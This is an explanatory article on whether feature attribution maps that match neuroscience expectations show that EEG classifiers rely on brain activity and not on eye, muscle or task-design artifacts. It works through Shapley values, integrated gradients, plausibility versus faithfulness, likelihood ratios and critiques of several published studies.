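# Do plausible feature attributions show that a classifier is not exploiting artifacts?

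## What are EEG classifiers, artifacts and feature attributions?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at electrodes on the scalp. An EEG classifier is a program that takes a short stretch of such a recording, often a few seconds, and assigns it a label, such as high or low mental workload, or an intention to steer left or right. Researchers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a set of example recordings. Uses include clinical diagnosis and brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device without moving.

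Scalp electrodes pick up signals from the eyes, muscles and heart as well as the brain. If any of these other signals differs between the labels, a classifier can be accurate without using brain activity. Many researchers therefore use feature attribution methods, which score each input by its contribution to the classifier's output, and compare the scores with what they expect from neuroscience. For mental workload, they expect changes in the theta band (roughly 4 to 8 Hz) at the front of the head and in the alpha band (roughly 8 to 13 Hz) further back. For steering, they expect a difference between the left and right sides of the head. How much a match proves depends on what the electrodes record and what the attribution measures.

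### What scalp electrodes record

Each EEG channel gives the difference in voltage between two or more electrodes, sampled many times a second. The brain's share of that voltage comes from patches of cortex, the brain's outer layer, in which many cells are active in step. It is tempting to picture each electrode as a microphone over the tissue directly beneath it. The physics is different. According to *Cortical substrates and functional correlates of auditory deviance processing deficits in schizophrenia*, a clinical EEG study, current from a patch about a square centimetre in size spreads through the head to nearly all the scalp electrodes. Brunner, Billinger and colleagues (2016), in *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, describe each channel as a linear mixture of brain and non-brain sources whose patterns on the scalp broadly overlap. For channel c at time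 t:

x꜀(t) = a꜀₁s₁(t) + a꜀₂s₂(t) + a꜀₃s₃(t) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the signals from the sources, and each a is a fixed number that measures how strongly one source reaches one channel. The sum includes sources in the brain, the eyes and the muscles.

*ICLabel* (Pion-Tonachini, Kreutz-Delgado and Makeig, 2019) explains how signals from the other sources enter the recording. The eye is positively charged at the cornea and negatively charged at the retina, so the voltage over the front of the scalp shifts when the eye rotates. Muscles in the face, scalp and neck produce electrical activity when they contract, and the heart's electrical signal can also reach the scalp. These signals are often larger than the brain's. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) puts typical brain signals at 5 to 20 microvolts and a blink at frontal electrodes at 100 to 200 microvolts.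 The table draws on both works.

| Source | Where on the scalp | Main frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Nearly everywhere, in varying strength | Often 5–30 Hz |
| Blinks and vertical eye movements | Front | Below about 7 Hz |
| Sideways eye movements | Front and temples | Up to about 20 Hz |
| Muscle | Many channels | 20–300 Hz and beyond |
| Heartbeat and pulse | Near the neck and face | Slow, rhythmic waves |
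| Sweat | Varies | Below 0.5 Hz |
| Mains electricity | Varies | 50 or 60 Hz |

Researchers try to undo the mixture with independent component analysis (ICA), which estimates the separate sources by assuming that they are statistically independent and that each keeps a fixed pattern on the scalp. ICA does not label the components, so an expert or a second program has to decide which come from the brain. In one dataset, the labelling program in *AutocleanEEG ICVision* (2025) classed 35.5% of components as muscle, 30.6% as brain, 16.9% as eye and 0.8% as heart. Nearly all the rest were noise from single channels. These percentages are based on counts of components, not on each source's share of the voltage. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues note that in recordings with 64 or more channels, most components fit no clear category, either because they hold noise of unknown origin or because ICA has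 left several sources mixed together. Cleaning a recording therefore reduces eye and muscle activity but may not remove all of it.

### From recording to classifier input

There are two common ways to feed a recording to a classifier. The older one summarises it as band power, the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. Welch's method, a standard procedure, cuts the recording into short windows, computes the strength of every frequency in each window and averages the results across windows. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues take the median instead, because movement artifacts are common and a few extreme windows would distort the average. Adding up a channel's strengths between 4 and 8 hertz gives its theta power. With 64 channels and two bands, the classifier receives 128 numbers.

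The other way is to give a neural network the voltages themselves. EEG foundation models are large models pretrained on many unlabelled recordings and then adapted to a task. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes their input as a table with one row per channel and one column per time point, which the model cuts into short patches. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, LaBraM, which was pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG. Each input window in that paper lasts four seconds at 200 samples a second, so a window with 64 channels contains 51,200 numbers.

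The classifier's input also determines what an attribution can describe. If the input is band power, a score can refer directly to theta power at a frontal electrode. If the input is raw voltage, a score refers to one channel at one instant, and researchers need a further step before they can compare it with the neuroscience literature. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues combine the scores across time into a scalp pattern. Ma and Wang disturb one frequency band at a time and measure the effect on the classifier's output.

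### Artifacts and shortcuts

An artifact is a part of the recording that does not come from the process the classifier is meant to measure, so what counts as an artifact depends on the task. For instance, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats from the EEG as a check on their attribution method, and for that task the heart's contribution was the signal. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the general point that people define the task and the data alone do not determine it.

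A shortcut is any cue that predicts the label in a dataset without being what the classifier is meant to detect. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car-recognition program that relies on the highway in the background. The program can be highly accurate as long as cars and highways appear together, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage it from relying on the highway. Not every artifact is a shortcut. Mains hum, for example, is an artifact, but it can't help predict the label if it is equally strong under both labels. A shortcut can also be a brain response, which is not an artifact in the usual sense of eye or muscle activity. In the recordings of imagined movement that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues study, a marker on the left or right of a screen indicates which fist to imagine closing. The brain's response to seeing the marker could therefore predict the label, and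 so could eye movements towards it.

Researchers call succeeding through a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to slight changes in its questioners' posture when the taps reached the right number.

### Feature attributions

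A model takes an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d, and produces an output f(x), such as a workload score. An attribution gives each feature i a score φᵢ for its contribution to that one output. Most methods need a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Common choices are all zeros and the average recording. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main families of methods in a common notation. Many of them aim for completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

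The cheapest method is gradient times input. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A gradient describes the model only at one point. If the output has already levelled off there, the gradient is close to zero even for a feature that did much to raise it. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

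φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the actual recording. In practice, a program takes 20 to 300 steps along the line. The resulting scores satisfy completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in a set S are known. Then

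φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The bracket on the right is the change in the expected output when feature i joins the set. The factor with the factorials is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is thus the average effect of revealing a feature, taken over all the orders in which one could reveal them. Exact computation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features, so for most models the software works from a sample of sets.

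Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) applies to models built in layers, such as neural networks. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output f(x), which they call relevance, and pass it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Their basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

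Unit j in the later layer divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Unit i's contribution is its activation aᵢ times the weight wᵢⱼ of its connection to unit j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues point out that many other ways of dividing the relevance also conserve the total.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It replaces a feature, or a group of features such as one whole channel, with its baseline value and records the change in the output:

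φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

These definitions can give different scores for the same output. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either one brings the output to zero, so its scores add up to 2. Sarpong and Commey also move the baseline to (1, 0), and integrated gradients then gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. All of these scores are correct, but they come from different comparisons, so a reader has to know which comparison produced them.

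### A worked example

For a linear model the Shapley formula becomes very simple. Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, with features that are statistically independent of one another. Before feature i is known, its expected contribution is its weight times its average; afterwards, its contribution is its weight times its actual value. The difference is the same whichever other features are already known, so averaging over all the orders changes nothing:

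φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee state this result, and Aas, Jullum and Løland prove it in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). Suppose a workload classifier has three inputs and the constant b = −2. The numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Feature | Weight | Average | Value in this window | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal theta | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 × 2 = +1.0 |
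| Parietal alpha | −0.3 | 10 | 7 | −0.3 × −3 = +0.9 |
| Eye channel | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 0.2 × 10 = +2.0 |

The model's average output is −2 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 1, and its output for this window is −2 + 3 − 2.1 + 6 = 4.9. The difference of 3.9 equals the sum of the three scores. The eye channel has the largest attribution despite having the smallest weight, because its value in this window is furthest from its average.

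In another window, the eye channel might be exactly 20, theta 7 and alpha 6. The scores would then be +1.5 for theta, +1.2 for alpha and 0 for the eye channel, even though the model still gives that channel a weight of 0.2. A single attribution describes only one output, so researchers have to combine many to describe the whole model.

The baseline also matters here. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and a common version of LRP all give each feature in a linear model the same attribution, its weight times its value. In the first window, the attributions are +3.0 for theta, −2.1 for alpha and +6.0 for the eye channel. Alpha's attribution has changed from positive to negative because an alpha of 7 raises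 the workload score relative to the usual alpha of 10 but lowers it relative to no alpha at all.

Real EEG features are not independent, because every channel mixes the same sources. For example, an eye movement raises both the eye channel and frontal theta. The expected output when only some features are known therefore depends on whether we assume that the unknown features keep their usual relation to the known ones, and the two assumptions give different Shapley values.

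### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. For an EEG attribution, that means how well it agrees with what experts in the field expect. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computes.

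An explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Conversely, in the first window of the worked example, the large score for the eye channel exactly describes the model's arithmetic, but a neuroscientist would find it an implausible explanation of mental workload.

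Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. A person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect faithfulness to come in degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Researchers have not settled how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

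### Attribution maps and activity maps

EEG researchers usually present attributions as a coloured outline of the head seen from above. They have long shown brain activity the same way, so the two kinds of map are easy to confuse. An activity map shows a property of the recordings, such as average theta power at each electrode or the difference in power between high and low workload, and doesn't require a classifier. An attribution map depends on both the recordings and a trained model, and shows how much each electrode contributed to that model's output.

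In the first window of the worked example, an activity map of departures from the average would show theta up by 2, alpha down by 3 and the eye channel up by 10. The attribution map would show +1.0 for theta, +0.9 for alpha and +2.0 for the eye channel, so alpha is negative on the activity map but positive on the attribution map. If training had given alpha a weight of zero, the activity map would still show its fall, but its attribution would be zero.

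Attribution maps can also vary between training runs on the same recordings. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained their model several times on the same data to predict emotional arousal. The attribution patterns were almost identical, except that every sign was reversed in some runs. They draw their attribution maps with a flat patch of colour around each electrode, instead of the usual smooth shading, so that readers do not mistake them for maps of activity.

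## What is the argument from plausible attributions, and how strong can it be?

When an attribution map agrees with neuroscience, researchers often conclude that the classifier has learned brain activity and not an artifact. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The attribution is faithful, so the features with high scores are the ones the classifier uses.
2. Those features reflect known physiology, such as frontal theta for mental workload.
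3. A classifier driven by an artifact would have highlighted something else.
4. So the classifier uses genuine signal.

Comparing the attribution map with the literature tests only whether the highlighted features match known physiology. Separate tests are needed to establish whether the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects the features the classifier uses. Which features the map would highlight if the classifier relied on an artifact depends on how that artifact appears in the recording.

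A plausible map also does not by itself rule out artifacts, because a classifier can use brain activity and an artifact together. The one in the worked example used theta, alpha and an eye channel. A faithful map with a high score for frontal theta shows that the classifier uses frontal theta. To conclude that it uses no artifact, a researcher must also know that any artifact it used would be visible on the map.

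### Published examples

In *Keeping pilots in the loop*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 24 cadet pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. Each pilot flew three cruises of about an hour: one with autopilot and automatic thrust, one with autopilot only, and one by hand. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and, for each window, mapped the power in five frequency bands across the scalp. They trained neural networks on these images to identify the level of automation, and the best network classified 99.18% of the test windows correctly. A second classifier, which separated attentive from inattentive pilots during the fully automated flights, was 99.07% accurate.

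Yiu and colleagues used SHAP to explain the classifier's outputs. Strong delta (below 4 Hz) and theta waves counted towards full automation, while strong beta (13 to 30 Hz) and gamma (above 30 Hz) waves counted towards the other two conditions. The literature links slow waves to drowsiness and fast ones to alertness, so they concluded that the classification "aligns with the theoretical background and is trustworthy". The explanations cover one randomly chosen window per class, or five of 112,243 windows. They also come from a simpler network than the most accurate one.

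How the researchers chose the test data matters more. They shuffled the windows within each pilot's recording at each automation level and set aside 10% for testing. A recording had about 1,559 windows on average, so about 156 were used for testing and the rest for training and validation. Because the automation level was the same throughout a recording, a network could learn to recognize each recording, perhaps by how well each electrode touched the scalp during that hour, and get the label right without detecting anything about the pilot's state. This is leakage, meaning information shared between training and test data that inflates the measured accuracy. Yiu and colleagues varied the order of the flights across pilots, which removes any consistent effect of order, but every recording still has a single label.

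SHAP could not reliably expose this because the images contained only band power. A difference in electrode contact would reach the network as a difference in band power, and SHAP would score it as band power. The network could therefore achieve the high accuracy and yield the sensible explanation, but still fail on a new pilot.

Askari, Ensafdoust and colleagues (2026) state the inference most directly in *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification*. They used EEG, muscle activity and skin conductance to classify braking, lane changes, acceleration and turns by 30 people in a driving simulator. Their classifier was right for 80.91% of the test windows, while always answering "brake" would have scored about 36%. SHAP gave EEG 75.2% of the total weight, though EEG also supplied 59 of the 64 channels. They cited the alpha and theta features and the left-right asymmetry during turns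 as evidence that the model "is not merely exploiting statistical artifacts".

The asymmetry in that study comes from electrodes on muscles, not from the EEG. Turning a wheel uses the two sides of the upper body differently, so the muscle signal is legitimate for this task, but we can't tell from it whether the EEG features reflect the brain. Askari and colleagues split 17,882 windows into training (80%) and test (20%) sets with the same mix of manoeuvres. They do not describe keeping any driver out of the training data.

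Ma and Wang make a similar inference about foundation models. In their main example, the model CBraMod separates 34 patients with depression from 30 healthy people. For the healthy group, the highest attributions fell mostly at the back of the head, where resting alpha is strong. For the patients, they fell at frontal and central electrodes, and Ma and Wang cite earlier findings of abnormal frontal activity in depression. They describe the agreement with established markers as "validating meaningful neural representations", although they add that their maps may also expose a reliance on artifacts. They report no classification accuracy, and their maps average only windows that the model classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, which excludes its errors and less confident classifications.

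Unlike the two simulator studies, Ma and Wang also tested whether the attributions are faithful. They masked each of the 19 channels in turn, measured how much the model's output fell, and compared the resulting ranking of channels with the ranking by attribution. With integrated gradients, the rank correlation was 0.981 for the healthy group and 0.972 for the patients, where 1 means identical rankings. This is good evidence that CBraMod depends on the highlighted channels, but it doesn't show which signals in those channels the model uses, since a frontal channel contains both frontal brain activity and eye movements.

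Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FM-Bench*, compare seven EEG foundation models on 14 datasets. They use integrated gradients "to infer the neurophysiological basis for model decisions" and do not claim to have ruled out artifacts. On a dataset labelled with five emotions, the maps for the two best models highlighted prefrontal and temporal channels, which Xiong and colleagues match to brain regions involved in emotion. Both models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) of about 43%, compared with 20% for guessing, and the test set contained the same people as the training set. A weak classifier can still be using a weak but genuine signal, but a reader who saw only the maps could not have told how poorly the models performed.

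### The best case for the inference

Comparing attributions with neuroscience is a real test because a classifier can fail it. If the highest scores fall on an eye channel, or on an electrode that was loose during half the recordings, the researcher has found a likely fault with very little effort. Ma and Wang's results include a partial failure of this kind. The gamma band received high attributions across much of the scalp in the healthy group, and Ma and Wang warn that this signal probably includes activity from head muscles and tiny eye movements.

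Expert knowledge is also independent of the dataset, because other laboratories linked theta and alpha to workload, with different participants and equipment, long before anyone trained the classifier. There is no particular reason to expect those findings to resemble a quirk of one dataset, such as an amplifier that was noisy on the days when the task was hard. Suppose a classifier receives five bands from each of 64 channels, or 320 features, and experts name ten of them in advance. A feature picked at random would be among those ten about 3% of the time. If most of the top-scoring features are among them, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

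This reasoning is sound, but although it rules out coincidence, it does not rule out every artifact. Eye and muscle activity typically overlap in location and frequency with the signals neuroscientists look for, as blinks do with frontal theta. A plausible map is therefore weaker evidence the more often classifiers that rely on artifacts also produce one.

### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Let S stand for a sound classifier, which relies on genuine signal, A for an artifact-driven one, and M for a plausible map. For simplicity, assume that every classifier is one or the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives

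P(S | M) / P(A | M) = P(S) / P(A) × P(M | S) / P(M | A)

The left side is the odds that the classifier is sound after the researcher has seen the map. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the researcher saw it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often sound classifiers give plausible maps divided by how often artifact-driven classifiers do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sound classifiers and 60% of artifact-driven ones produce a plausible map. Among 100 classifiers of each kind, 90 + 60 = 150 would produce plausible maps, and 90 of those would be sound. A researcher who began with even odds and then saw a plausible map should put the probability that the classifier is sound at 90/150, or 60%. That is an increase of only ten percentage points, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

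The next table keeps the figure for sound classifiers at 90% and the prior at 50%, and varies the figure for artifact-driven ones.

| Artifact-driven classifiers with a plausible map | Likelihood ratio of a plausible map | Probability of a sound classifier after a plausible map | After an implausible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
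| 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 9.5% |

In the top row, the map provides no evidence because both kinds of classifier give plausible maps equally often. To be about 95% sure from the map alone, the researcher needs reason to think that no more than one in twenty artifact-driven classifiers would have produced it. In the 60% row, an implausible map is much stronger evidence than a plausible one, lowering the probability from 50% to 20%. With figures like these, attribution maps are better for finding faults than for ruling them out.

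The conclusion also depends on the prior. An even prior is only an assumption, and *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) lists limited understanding of which brain features foundation models rely on as one of the field's main gaps. A lower prior is reasonable when the study design offers an easy shortcut, as when each recording has a single label and appears in both training and test data. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a prior of 20% to only 27%, and even a ratio of 9 raises it to 69%.

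None of the four studies estimates how often an artifact-driven classifier would have given the same map. That frequency depends partly on how many maps the researchers would have accepted as plausible. For a dementia dataset, Xiong and colleagues report that the better models focused on frontal, temporal and parietal channels, in line with the known spread of tissue loss in Alzheimer's disease. These are three of the five regions into which Ma and Wang divide the scalp. A single hot spot in a randomly chosen region would fall inside the expected area 60% of the time.

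Flexible expectations have the same effect. Researchers associate depression with an imbalance in alpha between the left and right frontal lobes, among other markers. Ma and Wang found that their maps for the patients were nearly symmetrical in frontal alpha, and suggest that the model probably combines the relevant information across electrodes and bands without showing it as a separate asymmetry. That may be true, but if an asymmetrical map would have counted in the model's favour and a symmetrical one does not count against it, this marker cannot distinguish a sound classifier from one that relies on artifacts.

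The choice of attribution method can also weaken the evidence. *STF-KernelSHAP* (Pérez-Rosero, Lopez-Boscan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with five others on imagined movement and attention-deficit disorder data. It measures fidelity numerically and separately examines whether the maps are physiologically plausible. This separation is sensible, since a researcher who chose a method only because its maps usually look plausible would tend to get plausible maps from an artifact-driven classifier too.

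A plausible map is stronger evidence when the researcher predicts the frequency band, region and direction of the effect before computing the map, and chooses a prediction that distinguishes brain activity from the suspected artifact. For steering, activity linked to hand movement should appear at central electrodes, whereas sideways eye movements should appear at the front and temples. A map confined to the central electrodes would then be much stronger evidence than one that included the front.

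### Why several maps add little

Researchers often present more than one map, from different windows, attribution methods or models. Maps of one classifier all depend on the same learned weights, so if an artifact produced the first plausible map, it will probably produce the next. Several such maps are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent maps. If five plausible maps were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which would raise a prior of 50% to 88%.

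The calculation for a second map has to take the first as given. Suppose that, after one plausible map, a sound classifier produces a second plausible map 98% of the time and an artifact-driven one does so 95% of the time. The second map then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and raises the probability that the classifier is sound from 60% to 61%.

Attribution methods can agree because they are mathematically related. One of the methods that Ma and Wang use, GradientSHAP, extends integrated gradients by averaging over several baselines or paths. For CBraMod on a set of normal and abnormal clinical recordings, the two methods chose the same top five channels for both labels, and their rank correlations with the masking test matched to three decimal places. Their agreement should not be counted as independent evidence. Less closely related methods sometimes disagreed sharply.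 When Ma and Wang tested which moments in a recording mattered for detecting a type of epileptic discharge, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.8 with the masking test for CBraMod, and occlusion had −0.7. With only five time segments to rank, neither correlation was statistically significant.

An attribution map that stays the same when the recording changes is not independent confirmation either. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on eight datasets in which the maps kept their spatial pattern even when perturbing the input made the models' predictions worse. In those cases, the maps did not reflect a change that affected the output.

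Training a second model helps somewhat more, because it could have learned a different solution. Ma and Wang found frontal channels among the most important for depression in both CBraMod and another model, EEGMamba, and took this to support the clinical reading. But both models were trained on data from the same 64 people. If the patients blinked more than the healthy group, both models could have learned that difference. Data from other people, recorded elsewhere, would be a more independent check.

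### When a plausible map is necessary

Some claims require a plausible map. If a company claims that its monitor measures workload through frontal theta, a faithful map with no contribution from frontal theta refutes the claim, however accurate the monitor is. A neuroscientist who wants to use a classifier to study theta also needs a faithful map to show that theta contributes. By contrast, the claim that a classifier predicts workload in new people does not require any particular map.

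A trustworthy EEG classifier can have an implausible attribution map. Brain signals spread across the scalp, so a classifier can pick up the expected activity far from the expected place. It can also give weight to a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the label but helps to cancel noise in another feature. Or it could be using real brain activity that nobody has described yet.

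Whether a map looks plausible can depend on the attribution method. For normal clinical recordings, Ma and Wang expected high scores at the back of the head, at electrodes O1, O2, P3 and P4. With the model LaBraM, the top five channels from integrated gradients included O2 and P3, but the correlation with the masking test was −0.146, which is no better than chance. The top five from occlusion included none of the four expected electrodes, but its correlation was 0.720. Occlusion has an advantage on this test, since it also works by masking channels. Still, a researcher who looked for high scores at the back of the head would have preferred the map that was worse at identifying the channels LaBraM depended on.

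## Can an artifact produce the expected bands or asymmetry?

The third step of the argument assumes that if an artifact were driving the classifier, the attributions would have highlighted something other than known physiology. This requires that, for workload, little besides mental effort raises theta at the front of the head or lowers alpha further back, and that, for steering, little besides the intention to turn makes signals from the left and right sides of the head differ. But blinks, eye movements, muscle tension, drowsiness and changes on the screen can each produce part of these patterns.

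### The expected workload pattern

Researchers often vary workload with one of two tasks. In the n-back task, participants see a series of items and judge whether each one matches the item n places earlier, so a larger n means more to remember. In NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), participants track a target, watch instruments, manage tanks of liquid and answer radio calls, all at the same time.

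*Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025), a review of 83 studies, describes the usual expectation that frontal theta rises and parietal alpha falls as a task gets harder. *Linking the multiple-demand cognitive control system to human electrophysiological activity* summarises a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 723 participants in which, on average, theta rose by 0.68 standard deviations and alpha fell by 0.25.

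Single datasets show these effects less consistently. Schroeder (2025), in *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, recorded 80 people in four datasets, with three levels of difficulty in each task. In the MATB, theta rose across most of the scalp as the task got harder. After Schroeder subtracted the smooth background of the spectrum, which falls steadily with frequency and belongs to no particular rhythm, the theta increase remained only in small clusters of electrodes. Before the subtraction, alpha power in the MATB rose with difficulty at some electrodes, but after it, alpha power fell as the task got harder. In the n-back task, theta did not rise consistently.

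A classifier that receives ordinary band power could therefore learn that high alpha means high workload, the reverse of the textbook relation. An attribution map that shows only the size of each score, not its sign, would still highlight alpha and look plausible.

### Blinks and eye movements

Kappel, Looney and colleagues (2017), in *Physiological artifacts in scalp EEG and ear-EEG*, measured which frequency bands artifacts affect by asking nine people to produce artifacts on purpose. The participants listened to noise that pulsed 40 times a second, which evokes a steady brain response at 40 Hz. The researchers compared that response with the rest of the activity in each frequency band, first while the participants relaxed and then while they blinked, moved their eyes or clenched their jaws.

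Blinks added significant interference in the delta and theta bands across the whole scalp, especially at the front. Sideways eye movements mainly affected theta and alpha at the front and alpha at the temples. The frontal electrodes included Fz, on the midline, where researchers look for workload-related theta. The movements were exaggerated, with one blink a second and gaze sweeps of 25 degrees to each side, so the experiment shows which bands and regions eye activity can affect but not how much of it an ordinary recording contains. *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity*, a guide to removing eye artifacts, puts eye movements at 3 to 15 Hz, which covers all of theta and alpha.

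Eye activity helps a classifier only if it also differs between the conditions. *Efficient Workload Classification based on Ignored Auditory Probes* describes a case where it probably did. Eight people performed the MATB while ignoring occasional tones, and a classifier used the EEG response to the tones to separate low from high workload with 90.5% accuracy. Its spatial filters, which combine electrodes to strengthen the useful signal, drew partly on prefrontal sites. The researchers suspected leftover eye activity, because they had removed only two of 32 estimated sources. They note that blink frequency varies with task difficulty, and that an unexpected sound triggers a reflexive blink, which is weaker when people multitask.

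More thorough cleaning may still leave information about the eyes. In *Brain-Computer Interface Based on Generation of Visual Images*, participants blinked or looked up, down, left or right. After the researchers used ICA to remove the eye components, a classifier still recognised the five actions 37% to 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from brain activity that accompanies eye movements, which ICA should leave in place, but a classifier trained on the cleaned recordings could still have learned what the eyes were doing.

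### A faithful attribution to the wrong source

Let the theta-band voltage at Fz be s(t) + b(t), where s comes from the brain and b from blinks. Power is the average of the squared voltage:

average of (s + b)² = average of s² + average of b² + 2 × average of s·b

If blinks occur at times unrelated to the brain's theta rhythm, the last term averages to zero, and measured theta power is the sum of brain theta and blink energy. The table gives invented values in arbitrary units for an easy task and two versions of a hard one.

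| Condition | Brain theta | Blink energy | Measured theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Hard task, only blinks change | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Hard task, only the brain changes | 35 | 10 | 45 |

Suppose that a classifier receives theta and alpha power, and that alpha is the same in both tasks. Training might give it the formula

f = 0.1 × theta − 4

where a positive output means high workload. With equal numbers of easy and hard windows, average theta is 40. In a typical hard window, the Shapley value of theta is 0.1 × (45 − 40) = +0.5 and that of alpha is zero.

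This attribution is perfectly faithful, since theta is the only feature the classifier uses, and plausible, since theta at Fz should rise with workload. But if only the blinks changed, brain theta was 25 in both tasks and the whole score of +0.5 comes from blinks. If only brain theta changed, the classifier would receive the same inputs, learn the same formula and have the same attribution. The map's likelihood ratio between these two cases is therefore 1. A better attribution method would not help, because the classifier never receives brain and blink theta separately.

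If only the blinks differed between the tasks in the training data, a person doing the easy task in dry air might blink often enough to raise the blink energy to 20, and the classifier would classify the workload as high. To find out whether brain activity also differed, a researcher could remove the blinks and train again. With perfect removal, theta would still differ by 10 between the tasks if brain activity had changed, but would be the same in both if only the blinks had.

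More electrodes can also help distinguish blinks from workload-related theta, because blinks are strongest on the forehead and this theta is strongest around the frontal midline. This works only if the cap includes forehead electrodes and the classifier gives them weight.

### What the participant sees and does

Eye activity can imitate the rise in frontal theta, but it adds power and so cannot directly lower parietal alpha. A busier screen can lower parietal alpha. Pušica and colleagues note that tasks involving visual attention and search reduce alpha over the back of the head, particularly on the side opposite to where the person is attending. If the hard version of a task shows more objects, alpha may fall because there is more to look at, even if the participant finds the task no more demanding. Removing eye and muscle activity would not remove this signal, because it comes from the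 brain, and it would still match the expected band, region and direction of change.

Such differences are common in workload research, according to *Cognitive state monitoring and the design of adaptive instruction in digital environments*. In one of its examples, a classifier separated rest from mental tasks with over 90% accuracy, but only the tasks required participants to look at arrows or numbers and press keys.

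The MATB has a similar problem when researchers make it harder by adding subtasks. Pušica and colleagues describe a study in which only the hardest of three levels included the radio calls, so a classifier could have identified that level by detecting that the participant was listening to speech. They recommend keeping the same subtasks at every level and changing only how often each one requires a response. In one study that did this, a classifier distinguished rest, low workload and high workload with 59% accuracy, and it often confused low with high.

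Pušica and colleagues go too far in arguing that, with this design, any difference in the EEG must come from workload. More frequent events also bring more eye movements, key presses and changes on the screen. The design prevents a classifier from recognising a missing subtask, but the classifier could still use how often the eyes move.

### Muscle tension

*How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026) reports that most scalp power above 20 Hz in an awake person comes from muscles, as shown by recordings of people under temporary paralysis. Muscle activity can also imitate brain effects at frequencies as low as the alpha band. In Kappel and colleagues' experiment, jaw clenching significantly affected the gamma band in every scalp region.

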